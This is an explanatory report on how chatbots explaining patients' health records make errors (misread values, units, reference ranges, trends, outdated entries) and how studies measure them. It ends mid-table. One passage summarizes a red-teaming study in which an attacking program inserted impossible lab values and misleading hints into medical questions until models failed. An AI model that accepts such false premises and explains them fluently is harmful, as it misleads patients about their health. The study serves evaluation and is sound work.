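# Errors in AI Explanations of Patients' Own Health Records, and How They Are Caught

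## How a chatbot comes to explain a patient's record

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot can explain patients' medical records to them. The patient supplies a blood test, a scan report or an entire medical history, and a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, explains it in everyday language. Millions of Americans now use chatbots in this way. The explanations are often right, and most people who ask chatbots about their health say the answers help. But some explanations contain errors. The model may compare a result with the wrong reference range, or treat a pill the patient stopped taking years ago as a current medication. No clinician reads a consumer chatbot's explanation before the patient does, so the harm from an error depends a good deal on who or what catches it afterwards.

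### What is in the record

A personal health record is the patient's own copy of their medical data, including lab results, diagnoses, medications, reports and visit notes. Most Americans know it through a patient portal, the website or app where a hospital or clinic posts results and messages. Part of the record is structured, meaning that each item has its own labeled field, as lab values, medication lists, allergies and vital signs usually do. The rest is prose that clinicians wrote mainly for one another, such as radiology reports and discharge summaries.

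Even a single lab result has several parts. Suppose a patient's potassium comes back as 5.4 mmol/L, with an H for "high" and a reference range of 3.5 to 5.1. A reference range usually covers the middle 95% of healthy people. Below the number there may be a comment that the specimen was "slightly hemolyzed", meaning that red blood cells burst in the tube and leaked potassium into the sample, so the true level may well be normal. That comment can matter more to a doctor than the H, but a patient reading the portal on a phone may never scroll down to it.

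### Why the patient often sees it first

American patients often read a test result before their doctor does, largely because of federal law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 banned "information blocking", meaning practices that interfere with access to electronic health data, and the federal rules that carry out the ban took effect in April 2021. Providers may still withhold a result in a few situations, such as when releasing it would endanger someone's life or physical safety, but not because of a general worry that it will upset the patient. Many hospitals therefore post results to the patient portal as soon as the laboratory finalizes them, even late on a Friday night.

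The same legislation pushed the makers of record software to offer a standard interface that lets an app chosen by the patient fetch the data. Many patients still move their records by hand.

Some patients use a chatbot while they wait to discuss a test result with a provider. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, surveyed 1,343 US adults between late February and early March. Of those who had used AI for health in the past year, 28% said a major reason was that they had received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. This group makes up about one in eleven of all US adults.

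### How many people ask, and what they want

KFF found that 32% of American adults had asked AI about their physical or mental health in the previous year. Of these users, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes. People who had uploaded such information make up 13% of all adults and 19% of adults under 30. The 41% figure comes from a subgroup of 458 people and has a margin of error of plus or minus six percentage points.

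Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found a similar total in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. They surveyed 3,488 adults in late June for Pew Research Center, a polling organization, and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes and 20% use them to help understand lab results. KFF's closest equivalent to the lab-result figure is 19% of adults, for explanations of medical tests, lab results or diagnoses. Among people who use chatbots at all, about half the population, Pew's lab-result figure is 39%, according to its detailed results (Pew Research Center, 2026).

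Pew asked whether people ever do this, while KFF asked about a broader category and only about the past year. The close match is therefore partly luck, but a fifth of adults is a reasonable working figure. Both surveys predate July 2026, when OpenAI let the general US public connect medical records to ChatGPT, so they mostly count people who pasted, photographed or uploaded something themselves. They don't show how many people have connected a whole record since.

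More people are using AI for health information. In a separate poll published in June, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults use AI tools for this purpose at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. OpenAI says more than 300 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health questions each week, up from 230 million in January, but many of those questions will have nothing to do with a record. Older adults, who are likely to have the longest and messiest records, are for now the least likely to use chatbots for health. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 17% of those 65 and over do so, compared with 44% of adults under 30.

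People mostly turn to AI for health information because it is quick. In KFF's spring survey, 65% of AI health users named quick information or support as a major reason, compared with 36% who felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Cost was a major reason for 19%, and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, told reporters that the average American appointment lasts under 15 minutes and that patients often have to sort through fragmented information alone, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

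In the Pew survey, 47% of people who use chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% called it somewhat helpful. But these ratings measure satisfaction, and readers can be as satisfied with a fluent wrong answer as with a right one.

Individual successes are easy to find, though the companies themselves usually report them. In Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026), an OpenAI executive recounts how ChatGPT flagged an antibiotic as risky for her, given her medical history. General knowledge about the drug would not have produced that warning, so the story shows what access to a record can add. But it is a single case, told by someone who works for the company that sells the product. OpenAI has also published a more ordinary example, from an early user named Blake who had several overlapping conditions. Blake used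 ChatGPT to turn scattered diagnoses, imaging results and surgery notes into a timeline to share with a physical therapist. OpenAI does not report whether anyone compared the timeline with the notes.

### Two routes into the model

The potassium result can reach a language model in the patient's hands or through an app.

Patients can transfer a record to a chatbot by hand by copying text from the portal, uploading a PDF or photographing a printout. Since October, the iPhone version of ChatGPT has also been able to scan several pages in a row and join them into one file, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Copied text keeps its characters but often loses its layout, so a table can become a string of numbers in which the range for sodium sits beside the value for potassium. With a photograph, the system has to recognize the characters in the image, and it may read 5.4 as 54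 if the decimal point is faint.

The patient also chooses what to include. Someone who crops the photo to the potassium result marked H, for high, removes the comment about the specimen and every earlier potassium test. A careful model can ask whether there is more, but it cannot check the record itself.

A connected record, meaning a personal health record that an app fetches directly from providers, avoids most of this copying. The patient picks a hospital or clinic from a list, signs in to its portal and consents. The app then transfers the data, which takes a few minutes, or longer for a large history. In OpenAI's first version, a partner company, b.well, supplied the link to US providers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). The potassium value now arrives in a labeled field with its unit attached, so it can't be misread from a photograph. But it arrives with the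 rest of the record, perhaps fifteen years of it, and software has to select from all that data.

Selection matters because a language model works from its input, the text and other data that the system assembles for each answer, and an entry that isn't selected can't inform that answer. For a question about potassium, a good selection would include the new result with its comment, earlier potassium values, recent kidney tests and the medication list. The input also includes the patient's question and the conversation so far. *Health in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's current help page for the product, gives no detail on how the selection works. ChatGPT may use connected data when it is relevant and the user allows it, and the user can add "@Health" to a message to make sure it does.

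The model then writes the explanation a fragment at a time, each fragment a likely continuation of the input and the text so far. It produces the "5.4" in the same way. Models usually copy a short number from their input correctly, but nothing in the process guarantees it. The explanation also mixes statements from the record, such as "Your potassium was 5.4", with statements based on medical text in the model's training data, such as "High potassium can affect the heart's rhythm". Both appear in the same typeface and tone, so the patient has little to tell them apart by.

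### Health in ChatGPT

OpenAI opened the connected route to American adults on free and paid plans on July 23, 2026. A trial version from January had a separate space for health conversations, but more than 70% of testers' health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The public version therefore lets people ask about their record in any chat.

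At launch users could connect four kinds of source:

- Apple Health, which collects data from iPhones, watches and other apps
- records from supported US hospital systems, including ones that run on Epic or Oracle Health, two large makers of hospital record software
- One Medical, a chain of primary care clinics that Amazon owns
- Function Health, a company that sells blood-test panels directly to consumers

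By the end of November, OpenAI was extending the product to its desktop app and to Android phones, along with Android's equivalent of Apple Health. According to OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), the connected accounts supply medical records, lab and test results, prescription information and vital signs.

The rules on permission have changed since the launch. In July, ChatGPT showed a prompt before it used connected data in an answer, and the user could allow this once or always. On September 14, OpenAI changed the default for new connections to "Allow low-risk actions". Unless the user chooses otherwise, ChatGPT now uses the record whenever it is relevant and asks for approval only before a sensitive step, such as emailing a running partner a training plan based on the data. OpenAI's reason was a fair one: more than 70% of Health users had already turned the prompts off. But patients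 also learned from the prompt that the next answer would draw on their own record, and without it they probably find it harder to tell a general answer from a personal one. Citations could help. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, an older help page for the trial version, said that answers could cite the connected records, but the company's current instructions do not mention the feature.

Patients can also get an explanation without asking a question. Since September 28, they have been able to select a lab result in the Health tab to see an explanation of what it means and how it has changed over time. ChatGPT can also send an update unprompted when new records arrive. It produces these explanations without details the patient might have typed, such as "I've been throwing up for two days" or "they had trouble drawing the blood".

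Patients can correct their lists of current conditions, current medications and family history. During setup, they can confirm an entry, mark it as no longer current or add a missing one. Later, they can make changes in the Health tab or by telling ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that a drug may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it, and it advises checking important details against the original source. A correction changes only the patient's profile in ChatGPT, so the next doctor will still find the old drug in the clinic's record. OpenAI does not describe a way to edit lab values, reports or visit notes, although patients can dispute them in conversation.

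The model that explains a patient's record depends on the patient's subscription plan and changes over time. In July, free users had GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users could choose GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, OpenAI moved ordinary chats to GPT-6 Luna for the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, and to GPT-6 Sol for most other subscribers. An error rate measured on one of these models may not apply to another. OpenAI had physicians test the product before release. The company says the product is meant to support medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

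Microsoft and Amazon, like OpenAI, have chatbots dedicated to health questions, and such tools typically let users connect their medical records, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. Microsoft introduced Copilot Health in March 2026. Amazon first offered its health assistant to One Medical's patients. Anthropic began letting paying US subscribers connect health records to Claude in January 2026.

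### Grounding, hallucination and omission

Whichever product wrote it, an explanation can go wrong by adding to the record or by leaving part of it out.

**Grounding** is how fully a reader can trace each statement about the patient to an entry in the record. "Your potassium was 5.4, above your laboratory's upper limit of 5.1" is fully grounded because both numbers appear in the lab result.

A **hallucination** is content in an explanation that the record does not support. For example, "Your potassium was also high last spring" is a hallucination if the record has no test from last spring.

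An **omission** is relevant information in the record that the explanation leaves out. For example, discussing the 5.4 result at length without mentioning that the specimen was hemolyzed is a serious omission.

Omissions are the harder of the two for a patient to catch. A patient who doubts the claim about last spring can look for the test in the portal, but nothing in the explanation prompts them to look for a missing comment. Whether an omission is counted also depends on how the record reached the model. If the patient cropped the comment out of the photograph, the model never received it, and a researcher will count an omission only if they compare the explanation with the full record instead of the photograph.

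Grounding also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model can correctly report a potassium result of 5.4 and then give bad advice about what to eat. It can also base a statement on an entry that is wrong. For example, lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, can raise potassium. If it is on the medication list, "your lisinopril may be contributing" is a sensible, well-grounded remark, but the patient may have stopped taking the drug two years ago.

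## Reading lab values, units and reference ranges

To explain a lab result, a model first has to read a row of the lab report, which contains the test name, value, unit, reference range and flag. A mistake in any of these can reverse the meaning of the explanation, and some mistakes are much easier to notice than others.

| Part of the row | On the report | Misreading | What the patient may conclude |
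|---|---|---|---|
| Test name | Ionized calcium 4.8 mg/dL | Calcium 4.8 mg/dL | "My calcium is dangerously low" (it is normal) |
| Value | Creatinine 1.52 mg/dL | Creatinine 1.25 mg/dL | "My kidneys are fine" (they may not be) |
| Unit | Creatinine 134 µmol/L | Creatinine 134 mg/dL | "My kidneys have stopped working" |
| Reference range | Potassium 5.4, range 3.5–5.1 | Potassium 5.4, range 136–145 (sodium's) | "My potassium is impossibly low" |
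| Flag | H | No flag | "Nothing here needs attention" |

A laboratory can measure total calcium in the blood or only the free part, called ionized calcium, which makes up about half. A level of 4.8 mg/dL is normal for ionized calcium but would be an emergency for total calcium. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, so a high level suggests that the kidneys are working less well.

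### Getting the numbers off the page

Patients who photograph or upload a report depend on the model to find the rows and copy them correctly. Shang, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured this step in *MedRepBench*. They sampled 8,000 reports that users had uploaded to an online medical service and kept 1,925 after removing duplicates, cut-off pages and poor images. The remaining reports are photographs, phone screenshots and PDFs, all in Chinese.

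Each model had to return every row of a lab report as five fields. Each field is scored by recall, which is the number of entries the model extracted correctly divided by the number of entries on the report. A row counts only if the model gets the test name right. Scoring stops at the number of rows on the report, so listing extra rows doesn't help, and an invented row can displace a correct one.

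Shang and colleagues ran the models with and without optical character recognition (OCR), separate software that turns an image into text. The table gives recall for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, one of the stronger image-reading models, and for DeepSeek-V3, which received only the OCR text.

| Field | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, image only | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, image plus OCR text | DeepSeek-V3, OCR text only |
|---|---|---|---|
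| Test name | 90.1% | 95.9% | 96.5% |
| Value | 76.3% | 84.7% | 88.8% |
| Unit | 79.3% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Reference range | 81.6% | 89.2% | 92.6% |
| Abnormal or not | 59.7% | 84.0% | 89.1% |

The value is the most important of the four fields that a model only has to copy, and the hardest to get right. Working from the image alone, Qwen found 90% of the test names but only 76% of the values, so about 15% of the rows it identified had a wrong or missing number. For the last field, the models had to work out whether the value lay outside its range. Shang and colleagues reviewed the failures by hand and found misread characters in small print, values placed in the wrong row or column of a complicated table, and abnormal results that the model missed because the mark flagging them was set apart from the number.

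These percentages don't directly measure how often ChatGPT misreads a photo today. Shang and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights and left out GPT, Gemini and Claude. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably read better. Recall also treats skipped and wrong rows alike, although a skipped row leads to an omission and a wrong one to a false statement about the patient. The value and unit had to match exactly, so a harmless difference in notation could count as an error. However, the clean-up removed blurred and low-resolution images, which a patient in a hurry might well upload, so the models may make more errors in real use than in the test.

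Shang and colleagues also had the models write explanations for patients, and scored them partly on factuality. An explanation was factual if evidence in the report strictly supported it, meaning that it agreed with the extracted fields and introduced no test, value, unit or range that wasn't there. This standard is close to grounding and has the same limit. A model judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) gave each explanation one score of 0, 1 or 2 for factuality, reasoning and clarity together. Qwen2.5-VL-32B did best, with 68% of its explanations scoring at least 1 and 51% scoring 2. For the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 26% and 6%. On a sample of 60 explanations, the judge's score matched the majority of three human reviewers 88% of the time.

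Even when an AI reads lab results from a connected record instead of a photograph, the labeled fields can be wrong. Hospitals name the same test in different ways, so software has to map the names to standard codes. In *Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability*, a system built on language models chose the right code for about 90% of tests in both a Chinese and an English-language dataset. With the better models, fewer than 9% of the English-language tests ended in a major error, such as a code for the wrong substance or for urine instead of blood. In the real cancer records used in *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, some test codes arrived with units that could not belong to them, and the researchers had to build a table of these mismatches by hand. If a model copies such an entry accurately, its explanation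 will match the record but still be wrong.

### A wrong unit and a wrong digit

Most of the world reports creatinine in micromoles per liter (µmol/L), while American laboratories use milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). A patient who has moved countries may have both in one record. Suppose the units are mixed up for a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 134 µmol/L.

Doctors usually convert creatinine into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*, from the US government's kidney disease institute, gives the current formula, known as CKD-EPI 2021. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dL it is:

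eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age

The formula needs mg/dL, so the first step is to divide by 88.4:

- 134 ÷ 88.4 = 1.52 mg/dL
- 1.52 ÷ 0.9 = 1.69, and 1.69^−1.2 = 0.53
- 0.9938^60 = 0.69
- 142 × 0.53 × 0.69 ≈ 52

An eGFR of 52 is moderately low. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease when eGFR stays below 60 for at least three months, so a patient with this result needs a repeat test and a conversation with their doctor.

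If the model skips the conversion and puts 134 into the formula as if it were mg/dL, the answer is about 0.2, which would mean that his kidneys had almost stopped working. The man would probably suspect a mistake, and a simple program that rejects impossible values would catch it, because nobody has a creatinine of 134 mg/dL.

If the model gets the unit right but swaps two digits, reading a creatinine of 1.52 mg/dL as 1.25, the formula gives an eGFR of about 66. A plausibility check won't catch this error, because 66 is ordinary for a 60-year-old man and above the cutoff of 60, and 1.25 mg/dL is within many laboratories' reference range. Someone has to compare the number with the report, or notice that the report marks with an H a value that the explanation calls normal.

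Unit errors can be plausible too, depending on the test. *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results* lists a conversion factor of 17.1 between mg/dL and µmol/L for bilirubin, the yellow pigment that builds up in jaundice. A bilirubin of 17 µmol/L is normal, but if it is misread as 17 mg/dL, it suggests severe liver disease. Doctors do see such values in very sick patients, so a frightened patient has no obvious reason to doubt the result.

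### Errors inside a calculation

The eGFR example has several steps, and a model can fail at any of them. Researchers have studied this with MedCalc-Bench, a set of about a thousand short patient descriptions, each paired with a question that requires one of 55 medical calculators. The original scoring was based only on the final answer and, for formulas like the eGFR, accepted anything within 5% of the correct figure.

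Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, removed 108 faulty cases and then used a model judge to check the formula, the values taken from the patient description, the arithmetic and the final answer. A case counted as correct only if it passed all four checks. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Some of that drop comes from a stricter rounding rule, which matters little to a patient. The rest is more worrying because it includes answers that were close to the right number but reached through incorrect steps. The paper's list of error types includes the mistake worked through above, 134 µmol/L used as 134 mg/dL, and the use of yesterday's creatinine in place of today's.

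GPT-4o is an old model, and models have become much better at calculation since. The benchmark also understated how well models performed. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators. In the kidney formula, for example, the code for men used 0.7 instead of 0.9. This error lowers the 60-year-old's eGFR from 52 to about 39, another wrong but plausible result.

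Krohn-Grimberghe then gave the models the formula along with the question, because doctors also look formulas up. This alone raised the accuracy of one mid-range model, GLM-4.6V, from 52% to 82%. GPT-5.2, with tools and extended reasoning, solved most of the cases that GLM-4.6V still got wrong, so its overall accuracy is an estimated 95 to 97%. The estimate assumes that GPT-5.2 would also have solved every case GLM-4.6V got right, which is likely, but Krohn-Grimberghe didn't check it.

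Once formula and arithmetic errors are largely eliminated, most of the remaining errors come from reading the patient's information. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a small language model extracted the values from the patient description, and ordinary computer code did the calculation. The model got 97.5% of the individual values right, but only 86.7% of the final answers were correct.

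The gap is about what one should expect. The 55 calculators need an average of six inputs each, and if each input has a 97.5% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is 0.975^6, or about 86%. Similarly, a model that copies each number correctly 99% of the time will make at least one mistake in roughly one in five 20-row lab reports.

### Does the model notice an impossible value?

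An absurd number is easy to catch only if a person or program checks for it. Ideally, the model itself would stop at a creatinine of 134 mg/dL and flag the unit as a possible error.

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, tested something similar by red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and had an attacking program alter them in up to six ways. One alteration replaced a single vital sign, lab value or dose with an impossible one, such as a body temperature of 48°C, and added a new correct answer stating that the text contained false or impossible information. Two physicians reviewed 100 of the altered questions and accepted 97% as valid.

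The attacker had up to five rounds per question and could combine its methods. By the end, the median model had failed on 94% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and the most resistant model, OpenAI's o4-mini, had failed on 69%. Pan and colleagues then tested six leading models on open-ended health questions, using three of the six alterations, and the failure rate averaged 76%.

These totals combine all the alterations, including misleading hints and reversed questions, so we can infer little from them about how often a model misses an impossible value when nothing else is altered. Pan and colleagues do identify impossible values as one of two alterations that worked well in both kinds of test. The setup was also adversarial, since the attacker kept going until the model failed, whereas a patient's misread photo is a single accident. The models are from 2025. Still, the result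 is a reason not to rely on the model to catch these errors. A model that accepts a false premise will often write a fluent explanation based on it, so one wrong unit can lead to several paragraphs about kidney failure.

### Why "outside the range" is weak evidence

Even if the model copies the row perfectly, it still has to explain what the number means. The obvious method, comparing the number with the reference range, is a weaker test than most patients assume.

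By design, about 5% of healthy people fall outside the reference range for any given test. If a healthy person has 20 tests and the results are independent, the chance that all 20 fall within their ranges is 0.95^20, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one H (high) or L (low) flag. In practice the chance of a flag is somewhat lower because many results are correlated. Someone with high hemoglobin, for example, will usually have high hematocrit too, so flags tend to cluster. Even so, a chatbot that treats every flag as a sign of a problem will regularly tell healthy people that something is wrong.

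The flag also doesn't show how far outside the range a result is. Potassium results of 5.2 and 6.8 may both be marked H, although the first may mean nothing and the second needs treatment the same day. According to *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data*, patient portals typically show results in tables that don't separate nearly normal values from clinically important ones. Drawing this distinction is one of the most useful things an explanation could do, but models don't always do it. In a test of *LLMonFHIR*, a phone app that answers questions about a connected health record, physicians found that most of the app's comparisons with reference ranges were accurate, but some described values just over the limit as far too high.

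Some printed limits, such as those for cholesterol, are clinical decision limits rather than reference ranges. *Medium-term biological variation of sodium, potassium and chloride in whole blood* distinguishes reference ranges from decision limits, which researchers derive from studies of what later happens to patients. A result over a decision limit means the person's risk is higher, even if half of all healthy adults are over it too. The two kinds of limit look identical on the page, and an explanation that confuses them will get the meaning of the flag wrong.

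An unflagged result can also mislead. For many tests, one person's results vary much less over time than results differ between people. The individuality index is the variation within one person divided by the variation between people. The lower it is, the less useful a shared range is for interpreting one person's result, and the Croatian guideline *Post-analytical laboratory work* warns that ranges are especially limited below 0.6. In *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers* (Shah, Li and colleagues, 2026), measures of red blood cells scored between about 0.2 and 0.6, while potassium, sodium, glucose and calcium scored between 0.7 and 1.2. Someone whose red cells have measured 84 femtoliters for years could reach 96 without being flagged, because a typical range is 80 to 100.

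With fifteen years of results at hand, a chatbot could compare patients with their own past instead. Shah and colleagues examined about 1.9 billion measurements from 1.45 million Israeli adults who had regular blood tests. The ordinary ranges marked 30% of these measurements as abnormal, far more than the 5% expected in healthy people, because many of these adults were not healthy. Ranges based only on each person's own history marked 47%, and those flags gave almost no information about who would later die. A method that combined personal history with population data marked 39%, and its flags were about as informative as the ordinary ones. On this evidence, telling patients that a result is unusual for them is more error-prone than telling them it is outside the ordinary range, even though it sounds more precise.

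### When the range is missing

Patients often type in only the number, without the laboratory's reference range, and the model then has to supply a range from its training data. That range may be wrong for the patient's laboratory, because laboratories use different equipment and methods.

Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025), in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, made 726,000 requests to three older OpenAI models for the reference ranges of common tests, always for the same imaginary 30-year-old man or woman. Across the 47 tests they could analyze, the upper limit typically varied by 16% of its average and the lower limit by 27%. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more consistent than GPT-3.5, and answers varied less for well-standardized tests than for tumor markers, for which laboratories differ most.

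Units were even less consistent. Meyer and colleagues had to exclude 75 tests because the models did not always write the unit the same way. One answer gave the range for hematocrit, the share of the blood that consists of red cells, as 0.36 to 0.45 percent, which is a hundred times too low. In another, the model multiplied a drug's normal blood level by the patient's weight.

Newer models will have improved on this, but the remedy for any model is to include the reference range from the report, which patients tend to leave out. Meyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which laypeople commonly omitted the range from their lab questions and ChatGPT showed an "overestimation tendency" of 31%.

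### When a change between two tests is real

Since September, ChatGPT has offered to explain how a lab result has changed over time. The risk is that it presents noise as a trend. If a patient's potassium was 4.9 last year and is 5.4 now, the statement "your potassium is rising" may be false even though the second result is higher.

Two measurements of the same healthy person will differ for two reasons. The laboratory's method isn't perfectly repeatable, and the body's own level moves around from day to day. The reference change value (RCV) is the smallest difference that these two sources are unlikely to explain:

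RCV = √2 × 1.96 × √(CVa² + CVi²)

CVa, the analytical variation, is how much results scatter when a laboratory measures the same material repeatedly. CVi, the within-person variation, is how much a stable person's true level fluctuates around its usual point. Both are percentages of the average. The formula includes √2 because each of the two test results carries this uncertainty, and 1.96 sets a threshold that a stable person would exceed only 5% of the time.

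Ahmad Ridzuan, Zamre and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical Imprecision and Reference Change Values for Longitudinal Monitoring*, measured the analytical part in 29 Malaysian primary care laboratories over 22 months. For creatinine they found a CVa of 2.7%, and they took a CVi of 4.4% from a European database. The calculation is then:

- 2.7² + 4.4² = 7.3 + 19.4 = 26.7
- √26.7 = 5.2
- √2 × 1.96 × 5.2 ≈ 14%

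So a creatinine result has to change by more than about 14% before the change is probably real. If the 60-year-old man with 1.52 mg/dL had a previous result of 1.40, the rise is 9% and could easily be noise. But his eGFR would have fallen from 58 to 52, and telling him "you have lost six points of kidney function" would be needlessly alarming. If his previous result was 1.25, the rise is 22%, and he and his doctor should look for a cause.

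The threshold varies widely between tests. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* gives about 3% for sodium, 13% for potassium and 56% for the liver enzyme ALT. The potassium rise from 4.9 to 5.4 is 10%, which is below the threshold, even though the new result is flagged for crossing the upper limit of 5.1. An ALT rise from 30 to 45 is also below the threshold, at 50%. A model that applies the same threshold to every test will misjudge changes in some of them.

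The formula also has weaknesses. *Models to estimate biological variation components and interpretation of serial results* notes that it assumes everyone fluctuates by the same amount. The result also depends on the inputs. The table that gives 13% for potassium puts creatinine at 21%, because it uses larger values for both kinds of variation. A threshold that stable people exceed 5% of the time will, like the reference range, produce false alarms when a model compares 20 tests at once. It can also miss a slow deterioration, since three successive rises of 8% are each below 14% but together amount to 26%. A good explanation would cover the whole series and describe a single small change as usually too small to interpret.

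### How accurate the interpretations are

Recent models interpret lab results very well in written cases. Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, gave 100 cases from a medical textbook to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 through the companies' ordinary websites. Each case described a patient's history, examination and first test results, then asked the textbook's questions. Two specialists scored the answers without knowing which model had written them.

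| | ChatGPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main diagnosis fully correct | 88% | 84% | 82% |
| Average score for interpreting results (1 to 6) | 5.6 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| At least one clearly unsafe or guideline-breaking recommendation | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| Multiple-choice questions correct | 96% | 95% | 94% |

With 100 cases, the difference between 2% and 5% unsafe answers could be due to chance. The threshold for labeling an answer unsafe was also high, and Ulutaş and Pekmezci stress that answers not labeled unsafe could still lead to too many tests or delay a patient's care.

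The larger problem is that these cases are little like the questions a patient would type into a phone. A textbook case contains the facts needed to solve it, neatly typed, and few irrelevant ones. The models may also have been trained on this textbook. The prompt asked for reasoning suited to a senior resident, a doctor late in specialist training, so the study did not test whether a layperson would understand the answers. Each model answered each case only once. The results do show that these models have the medical knowledge to interpret lab results, which was still in doubt a few years ago. *The application and challenges of ChatGPT in laboratory medicine* describes an early study in which ChatGPT answered only 51% of 65 laboratory questions correctly.

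There is less evidence on the questions laypeople ask, and it is older. The Spanish edition of the same review, *Aplicaciones y retos de ChatGPT en la medicina de laboratorio*, describes a comparison that used 49 real questions about lab results from Reddit and Quora. Ulutaş and Pekmezci also discuss this comparison and report that the evaluators frequently preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of medical professionals. This preference doesn't establish that the answers were accurate, because people can prefer an answer for being long and complete.

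The *LLMonFHIR* test was closer to how patients would use an AI connected to their records. Physicians rated the app's answers to a question asking for the patient's latest lab results, what they meant and how to improve them. The median accuracy score was 4 out of 5, but individual scores ranged from 0 to 5, a wider spread than for any other question, mainly because the app often failed to retrieve the relevant results from the record. When it found them, the physicians generally considered its summaries precise.

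None of these studies tested the chatbots most patients use on real reports. MedRepBench used real reports with other models, Ulutaş and Pekmezci gave the popular chatbots textbook cases, and the calculation and red-teaming studies used patient descriptions and exam questions. An accurate explanation depends on both reading the values correctly and interpreting them correctly, so a chatbot that does well on clean text can still give a patient a wrong explanation if it misreads a number in the report.

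Textbook cases also tend to leave out problems with the blood sample itself, a limitation that Ulutaş and Pekmezci acknowledge. The hemolyzed potassium sample is one such case, and the right interpretation is that the result may not reflect the patient's actual potassium level. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes an experiment on a related problem, in which trained healthcare professionals did better than GPT-4 at recognizing simulated results from blood contaminated with intravenous fluid.

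## Reading a long record: old, missing and contradictory entries

A model can copy every number on a lab report correctly and still mislead the patient, because the report may be three years old or superseded by a later note. With a single report, the patient usually knows when and why the test took place, but a model reading a connected record that covers fifteen years has to work out from the text which entries still apply and what is missing.

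### Why a full record is hard to read

Clinicians write notes one visit at a time, mainly for whoever sees the patient next, and nobody edits the notes into a single account. Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, collected the notes of 1,945 American patients, who averaged about 40 encounters each. Half of these records had more than 6,000 words, and the longest had 77,000. In a record that long, the latest statement about a drug may be one line near the end, after dozens of earlier lines that contradict it.

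Many of the earlier lines are copies, because clinicians often save time by starting from the previous note and changing only what is new. A statement that one doctor checked once can therefore appear in ten notes. Suppose a doctor writes "possible asthma" in 2021 and breathing tests rule it out in 2022. If later notes copy the old history, asthma will appear in the record many times and the normal test once. The repetition makes the diagnosis look well established, though nobody has confirmed it.

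The problem list, a running list of the patient's diagnoses, has a similar weakness. Adding a diagnosis takes a few clicks, but removing one requires deciding that the condition is over, and a busy doctor has little reason to spend time on that. Old infections and healed injuries therefore stay on the list alongside current conditions such as diabetes. Medication lists also keep outdated entries. One patient's record in the Google study listed a steroid injection under "current medications" with a note that she was not taking it.

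Records also have gaps, because each hospital or clinic keeps its own. In the trial version of ChatGPT's health feature, patients had to sign in to each provider separately, so records from a clinic they forgot or couldn't find would be missing. OpenAI warns users of the current version that connected information may be incomplete. To a model, a gap looks the same as an event that never happened. If a record lists no penicillin allergy, the patient may not have one, or may have had a reaction that was recorded only at another hospital.

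### What the record adds to an answer

Sayres and colleagues, who all worked at Google, wanted to know whether answers to health questions improve when the model can read the patient's record. They used Gemini 3.0 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, and paired the records with 2,257 questions from three sources:

- 884 short web searches, such as "Is snoring unhealthy?", which a model matched to patients who might plausibly ask them
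- 517 questions that a model built from common chatbot requests by filling in details from the patient's record, such as a cholesterol value
- 854 questions that patients had asked their care team by phone, which a model extracted from the nurses' notes and rephrased in the first person

Gemini answered each question three times, first with only the question, then with an added summary of about 270 words giving the patient's age, sex, diagnoses and current medications, and finally with the full notes in date order instead of the summary. A model judge rated all the answers, and clinicians rated the answers to 95 of the questions. Both could always see the full record, so they could mark down an answer that was fine in general but ignored something important about the patient.

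Ratings ran from −1 to 1. For helpfulness, 0 meant "moderately helpful", 0.5 "very helpful" and 1 "extremely helpful". For harm, 1 meant "innocuous" and lower scores meant more harm. The table gives the averages for the 95 questions.

| Rating | Question only | With summary | With full notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, clinicians | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Helpfulness, model judge | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
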